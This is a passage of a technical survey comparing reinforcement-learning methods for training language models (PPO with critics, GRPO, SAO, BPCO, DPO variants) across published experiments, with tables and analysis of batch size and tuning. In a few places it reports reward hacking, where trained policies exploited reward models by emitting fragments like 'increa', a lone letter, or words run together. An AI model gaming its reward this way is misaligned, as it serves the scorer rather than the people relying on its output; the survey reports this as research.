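It is less clear how much the critic's λ contributed. The run with only a pretrained critic has exactly the same scores on AIME and a science test as a run that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If these are the same run, the improvement from 29.4% to 41.9% came from lowering the policy's λ. That would be the opposite of what Ahmadian and colleagues found on short chat replies, where lowering λ hurt. Both results could be right, because long responses have more noise to remove and a pretrained critic makes bootstrapping less risky.

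A fixed λ still treats short and long responses differently. *VAPO* sets the policy's λ according to the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α = 1.5, λ is 0.993 for a 100-token response and 0.99993 for a 10,000-token one. In both cases the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 51%. With α = 0.1, the weight is about 0.005%. α therefore controls how heavily the policy's updates depend on the critic, regardless of response length.

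*VAPO* reports 60.4% on AIME 2024 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, more than ten points above DAPO, the strongest critic-free method at the time. VAPO kept several of DAPO's changes and added a loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses, so the critic may not account for the whole lead.

### One rollout per prompt

Agent training gave developers another reason to reconsider critics. Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at fixing a software bug, and seven take ten minutes while one takes an hour. GRPO can't use the seven finished attempts until the last one ends. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing during that wait, so the seven attempts are 50 minutes out of date when GRPO uses them.

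Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, remove this wait. Their method, SAO, generates one rollout per prompt and uses it as soon as it finishes. There is no group to average, so everything depends on the critic. They pretrain it on a large amount of data, use *VAPO*'s length-adaptive λ and make four further changes:

- The critic gets two updates for every policy update, which helps it keep up as the policy changes.
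- The critic's attention layers stay frozen, because they were the main source of unusually large gradients.
- GAE skips text that the environment produced, such as a program's output, and links the end of one action directly to the start of the next.
- A token drops out of the update if its probability has changed too much since generation, in either direction. PPO's clipping would still use the tokens that had moved the wrong way.

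They tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 128 rollouts per update. GRPO used the same number, as eight attempts at each of 16 prompts. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so they also ran GRPO with SAO's rule for dropping tokens:

| Benchmark | GRPO with SAO's token rule (%) | SAO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
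| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

SAO led by about four points on each of the four math benchmarks, where the model could run Python. Its 2.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, could easily be due to chance. The two methods scored about the same for the first 400 steps, so an experiment that ended by then would have shown no difference.

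Removing the repairs lowered the scores unevenly. Unfreezing the attention layers lowered the AIME score from 97.3% to 90.6% but barely changed the BeyondAIME score. Updating the critic only once per policy update lowered AIME by 2.3 points and BeyondAIME by 5.0. Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards did far worse, scoring 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. Those rewards came from older versions of the policy, so this is a weaker baseline than the average of a group sampled from the current policy.

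Hou and colleagues report that SAO was used in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026), another agent project, also adopts SAO's approach because each rollout is a resource-intensive session in a software sandbox. It describes the choice as an engineering trade-off, not as evidence that SAO beats GRPO in general.

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, reproduced the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without pretraining the critic. On math problems answered in a single turn, GRPO led this critic-based version by 11.1 points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. On math with a Python tool, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps but trailed by 1.4 after 500.

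Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. They measured its explained variance, the share of the variation in its training targets that its predictions account for. When policy training began, this was about −3 on plain math and −5 with the tool, so the critic was much worse than always guessing the average target. With the tool, accuracy lagged from the start and caught up as the critic improved, which fits their explanation. But on plain math, accuracy fell behind only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive. They suggest that a critic adds little to a group average on plain math. Their method starts with group averages and switches to single rollouts once the critic is accurate enough. It matched or beat GRPO early in training and scored higher later.

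### Fixing the recipe one step at a time

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the remaining causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach nearly full reward on such an easy set, so a failure would point to the algorithm. They started from standard PPO and made six changes:

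1. **A different clipping rule.** PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, which is strictest for unlikely tokens. The replacement, DPPO, limits the absolute change instead. With a limit of ten percentage points, a token at 1% could rise to 11% rather than 1.2%. At λ = 1, training collapsed with PPO's rule and stayed stable with DPPO. Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again, so Qi and colleagues used 0.99 as a stress test for the next changes.
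2. **Bounded predictions.** The rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic often predicted values outside that range. An arctangent function now squeezes its raw output $z$ into the range: $V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z$.
3. **Actual rewards as the critic's target.** This is VC-PPO's λ = 1 for the critic. With λ = 0.99, explained variance had approached 1 while training was still unstable, because the target contained the critic's own earlier predictions.
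4. **Raw advantages.** The recipe no longer rescales each batch of advantages. As the policy gets close to solving everything, the true advantages shrink toward zero, and rescaling turns the leftover noise into large updates.
5. **Reference answers for the critic.** The policy does not see them. This is optional.
6. **Length-adaptive λ.** With α = 0.4, it trained faster than λ = 1 and overfitted less than a fixed 0.99.

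The fourth change conflicts with Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments on programming, in which rescaling the advantages made PPO work. Their rewards were 0 or 10, so rescaling also brought very large advantages down to a normal size, which isn't necessary with rewards of 0 and 1.

Qi and colleagues then compared their recipe, BPCO, with Dr. GRPO using 16 responses per prompt. BPCO used one response per prompt. Both methods had the same total number of rollouts and the DPPO clipping rule:

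| Model | Training task | BPCO compared with the group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 math problems | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17,000 math problems | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 17,000 math problems | About equal |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts graded by a rubric | Faster, then about equal |

They also tested an older critic recipe that had separate λ values and length-adaptive λ but lacked bounded predictions and raw advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps. A team that tested only this recipe could have wrongly concluded that critics don't work on that model.

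The comparison uses equal numbers of rollouts but leaves out the critic's memory and computation. BPCO's batches also contained 16 times as many different prompts, which may have helped it regardless of the critic's accuracy.

### Why batch size can change the winner

*VAPO* used batches of 512 rollouts, and SAO used batches of 128. Wei and colleagues object that a comparison at one batch size cannot show which method is better in general, because larger batches reduce noise but not bias.

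Their model describes a method with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so 1 means exactly the right direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Averaging over $B$ rollouts divides the variance by $B$, and the expected alignment of one batch's update is then approximately

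$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The square root appears because noise makes the batch gradient longer without adding movement in the right direction on average. The model omits the gradient's length because common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel it out.

A critic can lower ν, but bootstrapping from its errors lowers $c$. A group average is noisier but better aligned. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ (invented values):

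| Rollouts per update | PPO's expected alignment | GRPO's expected alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 1,750 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover point, where the subscript P stands for PPO and G for GRPO:

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G\,c_P^2 - \nu_P\,c_G^2}{c_G^2 - c_P^2} = \frac{1{,}000\times 0.64 - 200\times 0.9025}{0.9025-0.64} \approx 1{,}750$$

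If PPO bootstraps less, so that its alignment rises to 0.93 and its noise scale to 400, the crossover moves to about 13,400 rollouts. Beyond that point, GRPO's alignment is at most 0.02 higher than PPO's, which would probably look like a tie in a training experiment.

The model may also explain why longer tasks favor critics. When a single reward between 0 and 1 arrives at the end, the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the noise scales of both methods doubled, the crossover point would also double.

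Wei and colleagues checked the model on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. The model's predictions had a median error of 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with five actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. PPO was less well aligned than GRPO at every checkpoint, as expected, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not always reduce noise. The researchers did not test these predictions this way on language models.

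### More than 1,200 training runs

The full study includes more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and batch sizes range from 4 to 65,536 rollouts. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but calculated advantages differently. Wei and colleagues also varied α, which controls how heavily PPO bootstraps.

In the control tasks, PPO outperformed GRPO at the smallest batch sizes in every setting except the shortest pendulum task. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched or beat PPO in 15 of 18 comparisons. On the pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO grew with the length of the task, from 4 rollouts with five actions to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. On the longest HalfCheetah task, PPO with lighter bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536 rollouts.

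Results were almost the same with no bootstrapping as with light bootstrapping, so in these tasks the critic can provide most of its benefit just by serving as a better baseline.

*Learning Without Critics?*, an earlier study by de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), fits this pattern. With only eight simulated environments running at once, PPO with its critic beat every critic-free method on four of five control tasks, all except CartPole, a short balancing task. GRPO's groups also mixed unrelated episodes, which gave it a worse baseline than when all responses answer the same prompt.

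For language models, Wei and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter model solved math problems in up to 4,096 tokens. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table gives average test scores:

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO (%) | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (%) | PPO, medium (%) | PPO, light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
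| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On math tasks, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 1,024 rollouts and tied with the other two versions of PPO at large batch sizes. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied only at 2,048. Each batch size was four times the previous one, so the methods could have started to tie on terminal tasks anywhere between 512 and 2,048.

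The math results are averages over three training seeds, but each terminal result comes from a single seed. The errors reported for the terminal tasks measure variation between repeated tests of the same model, not between training runs, so training again might not produce a tie. The math and terminal experiments also differ in model, data and training setup, so task length may not be the only reason GRPO needed larger batches on the terminal tasks.

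### What the critic costs

Wei and colleagues estimated the H100 GPU time each run needed to generate rollouts, train both networks and copy the new weights to the generating machines. PPO scored 33.8% on terminal tasks with 128 rollouts per update and took 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. At 2,048 rollouts, where all methods tied, GRPO needed 18 to 29% less compute than PPO.

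These figures leave out critic pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for terminal tasks and half an hour for math. Adding 50 to PPO's 91 gives 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's total. Several runs can also share one pretrained critic. The estimates also leave out the sandboxes' processors, and including them would favor smaller batches.

A more serious limit is that every terminal run had 200 updates, so the GRPO run with 512 rollouts per update generated four times as many rollouts as the PPO run with 128. GRPO with smaller batches and more updates might have reached the same score with fewer rollouts in total, but the study did not include such a run.

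On math tasks, PPO with heavy bootstrapping was among the most compute-efficient choices at small batch sizes. GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per update had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with larger batches. Critics seem most useful when generation takes a lot of compute. On terminal tasks, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so adding a critic would increase the total relatively little.

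### Critics that can see the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy won't have, such as a reference answer. This doesn't bias the baseline as long as the information doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next.

Wei and colleagues gave PPO's critic such information in all their main language-model runs. In a separate math test, they compared critics with and without it. At the last token, the critic given the answer explained 97% of the variation in rewards, and the other explained 53%. But the policies' accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 on the benchmark average. The answer improved the critic's predictions mostly near the end of a response, when the real reward was about to arrive anyway, and the two critics predicted about equally well near the start.

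Qi and colleagues had more success on their set of 40,300 problems, where showing the critic the answers improved AIME accuracy. Their responses could run to 24,000 tokens, so a better critic could make more of a difference. On the small set of 1,460 problems, the answers sped up training but made the model overfit sooner. On the open-ended prompts, showing the critic the grading rubric improved the critic's predictions but not the policy.

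### Search agents

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared three algorithms on Search-R1, a setup in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The scores are average accuracies over seven question sets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Searches per question (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 32.8 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 31.5 | 1.44 |
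| PPO | 42.2 | 29.7 | 1.97 |

REINFORCE scored best with both models, although its lead over GRPO on the larger one was tiny. GRPO's training often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE stayed stable. When trained with PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model made about two searches even for simple questions that it answered with one search when trained with the other methods.

Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE did well because it avoids both a critic's bias and the noise of a group average. This contradicts their appendix, where they report that REINFORCE also used five responses per prompt to estimate a baseline. Group sampling alone therefore can't explain why GRPO collapsed.

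PPO was also at a disadvantage. It generated one response per prompt, so if the batch size of 512 counts prompts, it learned from a fifth as many responses as the other methods. The description of its critic includes neither pretraining nor length-adaptive λ. The result is a good reason to be cautious about using standard PPO for search agents, but it does not show how PPO would perform with these changes.

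### What carries over to preference rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards. The argument about bias and noise does not depend on the source of the reward, so a critic should also help most at small batch sizes when the rewards come from a reward model. But the crossover points of about 1,000 and 2,000 rollouts may not apply. Chat replies are usually much shorter than chains of reasoning or terminal sessions, which should reduce the noise and allow group averages to match a critic with fewer rollouts. Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to training on human feedback outside agent tasks.

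Some of the repairs would also need changes. Bounded predictions require a known range of rewards, but a reward model's scores often have no fixed limits, and a KL penalty on each token can widen the range of the total reward. Yuan et al. and Wei et al. trained without that penalty. A question about sleep has no reference answer to give the critic, although a developer could write a grading rubric instead.

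Starting the critic from a reward model may also be less harmful. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that this initialization improved the first updates when training on short summaries. In that setup, the critic was predicting the same reward model's scores, and its predictions had fewer tokens over which to drift.

The closest test is Qi and colleagues' experiment with open-ended prompts, in which a language model graded each response against a rubric. BPCO learned faster, but the group baseline eventually caught up. Hou and colleagues also used a language model as judge, in a writing task where the preferred style changed during training. They found that SAO adapted faster than a method whose baseline was the average of the latest 128 rewards, but they did not compare it with GRPO.

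A better critic also cannot correct a reward model's mistakes, because it is trained to predict that model's scores. In the summarization experiments where two policies began running words together without spaces, the reward model scored that text highly. A more accurate critic might only have helped PPO learn to produce such text sooner.

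## Large sweeps over many algorithms

When many models are trained under the same conditions, closely related losses usually give similar results once each is well tuned. Differences are larger between online and offline training, and larger still between stable and failed runs. Only one of the four sweeps below reports results for PPO, so they provide little evidence about it.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compare both reinforcement learning methods and preference losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) covers only offline preference losses, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) covers only online methods without a critic.

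| Sweep | Size | Models | Methods with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues | Over 3,500 runs | 2B | PPO, actor-critic, GRPO, REINFORCE with and without a baseline, online DPO, IPO, best-of-N imitation and ten others |
| Li | About 240 runs | 0.5B to 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and 19 variants, GRPO, GSPO, CISPO |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 651 GPU-days | 3B to 14B | DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT |
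| Khatri and colleagues | Over 400,000 GPU-hours | 8B and one larger | GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, CISPO |

### Eighteen methods on a small model

Spangher and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on three tasks. Two used Reddit summaries, one scored by a learned reward model and the other by a formula that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. The third used HH dialogues and a learned reward model. The ten other methods were five preference losses (KTO, SLiC, GPO, EXO and DRO), a second form of rejection sampling, and four older reinforcement learning methods such as deep Q-networks.

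Each method got three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of one setting of its own. A larger Gemma model then compared the best version of each method with the supervised model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for eight of the methods:

| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
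| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N imitation | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N imitation (a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning) consistently performed best. On dialogue, however, IPO and best-of-N imitation did no better than PPO. They collected new preferences while training DPO, so its good results are not evidence that it works well on a fixed dataset.

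With 200 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. PPO trailed REINFORCE with a baseline by 10 or 11 points on both tasks, which is probably more than chance. The judge adds more uncertainty because it picked the right response only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that gave the better response every time would score 70%, and measured differences between methods would be 40% of the real ones. GRPO's 75% is above that limit and three other methods came within a point of it, so the mistakes probably favored the trained models.

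PPO's tuning was also limited. For PPO specifically, the search varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, but not λ, the clipping range or the number of passes over each batch. On both summary tasks PPO did best at the highest temperature tested, so a still higher one might have worked better.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that clipping and the KL penalty restrict PPO's updates too much. This explanation is less convincing because the actor-critic method, which has a critic but no clipping, did about as badly as PPO. A poorly trained critic would explain both results, and would fit Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that bootstrapping hurt PPO on similar tasks.

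Some broken policies earned high rewards. One answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa", and another wrote only the letter A. Ranking methods by reward alone would have favored the method that best exploited the reward model.

### Rankings that changed with model size

Li trained Qwen2.5 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The offline methods learned from pairs of the model's own attempts, and supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions. The GRPO variant generated four responses per problem and had no KL penalty. KTO, one of the preference losses, learns from single responses labeled good or bad. These are the main accuracies:

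| Training | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant beat DPO by 8.9 points but used about eight times as much GPU time. At 0.5 billion, it scored slightly lower than DPO, possibly because the smaller model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Li ran no online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO's lead holds at those sizes. Li also left PPO out of the comparison, although the software includes it.

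Li's most striking claim is that SimPO went from the worst offline method at small sizes to the best at 7 billion parameters. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, written $\ell$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\gamma\big)$$

where γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. Reaching that margin requires a gap of 5 in average log-probability, which means that each token of the preferred response must be, on average, about 150 times as likely as each token of the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, the paper that introduced the method, recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. At β = 2.5 the tokens need to be only 1.2 times as likely. SimPO's poor results at small sizes may therefore come from a setting that suits DPO.

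The way Li scored answers explains much of the reversal. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, while flexible scoring also looks for the answer elsewhere in the text:

| Training | 3B, strict (%) | 3B, flexible (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
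| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, DPO beat SimPO by four points at 7 billion parameters, and IPO and KTO also beat SimPO. SimPO's lead under the original scoring came mostly from formatting. Supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by about six points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by about five at 7 billion, and this reversal appears under both scoring methods.

At 3 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved the model under strict scoring, but every method in the table lowered its accuracy by about 20 points under flexible scoring. Li acknowledges the formatting problem but still uses the strict scores to rank the methods at this size.

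The 7-billion-parameter runs also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Li tried both approaches at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference, so this probably didn't cause the reversal. A bug that fed the training data in the same order whatever the random seed is a more serious problem. Li found and fixed it, then repeated the main offline runs at 1.5 billion parameters, where the ranking held. The repeated SimPO and DPO runs at 7 billion still have exactly zero variation between seeds, so each of those scores effectively comes from a single run.

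### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, averaged 38.2%. After correction for 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO.

The test was too weak to support Li's conclusion that changing the loss adds about one point. Scores typically varied by about two points between seeds. With five seeds, a variant would need a lead of roughly six points to pass the corrected threshold, so ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed. The experiment makes very large gains unlikely, but gains of three or four points remain possible.

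Each variant also ran at its default settings, which can mislead badly. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight offline losses separately, with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each. Their results on Reddit summaries and on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark were:

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) | Best β, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | – |
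| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

The best β varies by a factor of more than 3,000 between losses, so using the same β for every loss would make the comparison unfair. The best β also varies between tasks. On math with Qwen2.5 models, the closest match to Li's setup, SimPO did best at β = 20, which is 200 times Li's value. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points.

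Adding a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning can also change a method's score. The original ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one stage and scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval. With supervised fine-tuning first, as in DPO, ORPO scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Anyone comparing the published recipes would have attributed to DPO's loss a gain that came from the extra stage.

One difference that remained after tuning was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. At 8 billion parameters, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so a complete separation in the predicted direction would happen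 by chance one time in 70. The pattern also appeared with Mistral 7B and on math with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it was weak or absent in the 3-billion-parameter models and on math at 7 billion.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it does badly with either pointwise or pairwise losses, so pairwise losses should do better only on tasks of moderate difficulty. The results fit this explanation, but it is hard to test because the study had no independent measure of difficulty.

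The ranking within the pairwise group isn't stable. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, with overlapping margins of error. On Mistral 7B, SimPO was best on Arena-Hard and IPO was best on AlpacaEval. Meng and colleagues had reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried four combinations of β and γ for SimPO and found that SimPO averaged one point less than DPO on the same data. SimPO may be slightly better or worse than DPO in a given setting, but an 11-point deficit like the one in Li's sweep looks like a tuning failure.

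### Higher ceilings and faster progress

A method that is ahead early in training can still finish behind. Khatri and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out math problems. After $C$ GPU-hours of training, the predicted pass rate is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off.

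Batch size shows why the ceiling and the speed need separate numbers. With batches of 768 responses, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. With a batch size of 2,048, it gave 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30 (an invented figure), the curves predict:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
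| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

An experiment that stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would favor the smaller batches by a wide margin. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and closely predicted the next 50,000. Li's entire study used about 235 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

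The baseline was GRPO without a KL penalty but with DAPO's higher upper clipping bound, and each experiment changed one thing on an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the DAPO loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the performance ceiling considerably. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which corrupts the probability ratio, and the higher precision reduced this mismatch.

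Other choices mattered much less. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all gave similar results, so the bias that Dr. GRPO removes had little practical effect here. Sending each new set of weights to the generating machines immediately, even in the middle of a response, mainly made training faster.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost none of these reversals lowered the ceiling by more than the noise. Going back to the DAPO loss left the ceiling about the same but slowed progress, reducing $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. Going back to lower precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

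This is surprising because the same two changes had raised the ceiling when added to the original recipe. Their effects probably overlap. CISPO is less sensitive to errors in the probability ratio, and higher precision makes those errors smaller, so either one makes up for the lack of the other. Khatri and colleagues still list both in conference slides as ways to raise the ceiling, which is accurate for a recipe that lacks the other safeguards.

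The DAPO loss also needs more careful tuning, since changing its upper clipping bound changed its performance ceiling. CISPO performed about equally well with the ratio capped at 4, 5 or 8. GSPO worked across a range of settings too, but some of its runs suddenly got worse partway through training.

CISPO succeeded here but scored only 5.2% in Li's sweep. Li allowed ratios only between 0.8 and 1.2, and 73 to 85% of them fell outside that range. Nearly all ratios should be close to 1 when responses are fresh, so Li's result suggests a fault in the setup more than a weakness of the loss.

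None of these experiments included a critic or DPO. Khatri and colleagues tested an arrangement called "PPO-off-policy", but the name refers to a schedule for generating responses and updating the policy.

### How much the algorithm matters

Li ranks the choices by their effect on the score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online over offline training, and 1 for the loss. The order is plausible, but the numbers are not comparable because the prompts for the 0.5-billion-parameter models contained no worked examples, while those for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models contained eight. A larger model also costs more to run, so a developer usually picks the largest one they can afford and still has to choose an algorithm.

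Li also argues from the spread between methods, which shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH, a harder test, and 0.47 on general benchmarks. But all the models were trained only on GSM8K. On the general benchmarks, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so training had almost no effect there with any algorithm. The narrow spread on MATH may have the same cause. Testing whether the choice of algorithm matters less on hard problems would require training on them.

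The sweeps can't establish that data matter more than the algorithm either, because none of them varied the training data to measure its effect. Ivison and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, since the dataset mattered more there than the choice between DPO and PPO. The reward can also matter more than the algorithm, as the collapsed summaries in Spangher and colleagues' sweep show.

Implementation details can matter as much as any of these. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the precision fix alone raised the ceiling by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 gained by moving from the 8-billion-parameter model to a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

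Online methods often perform almost equally well in smaller tests. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports scores of 65.7% with RLOO and 65.3% with GRPO for models trained to find the right place to click on a screen. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO on Countdown puzzles.

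Algorithms with the same average score can still behave differently. When *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) replaced GRPO with PPO, the model solved more problems on all 32 attempts but fewer problems at least once. Entropy also fell faster with PPO, but the comparison used only one seed. The better algorithm would depend on whether users see one answer or a checker can pick from many.

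A tie also requires both runs to finish. For a team whose GRPO runs keep collapsing, as Xu, Lu and colleagues found with search agents, the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends starting with plain GRPO and changing the algorithm only in response to a particular failure, such as switching to Dr. GRPO's normalization when responses keep getting longer, or raising the upper clipping bound when entropy falls too early.

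## What developers report using

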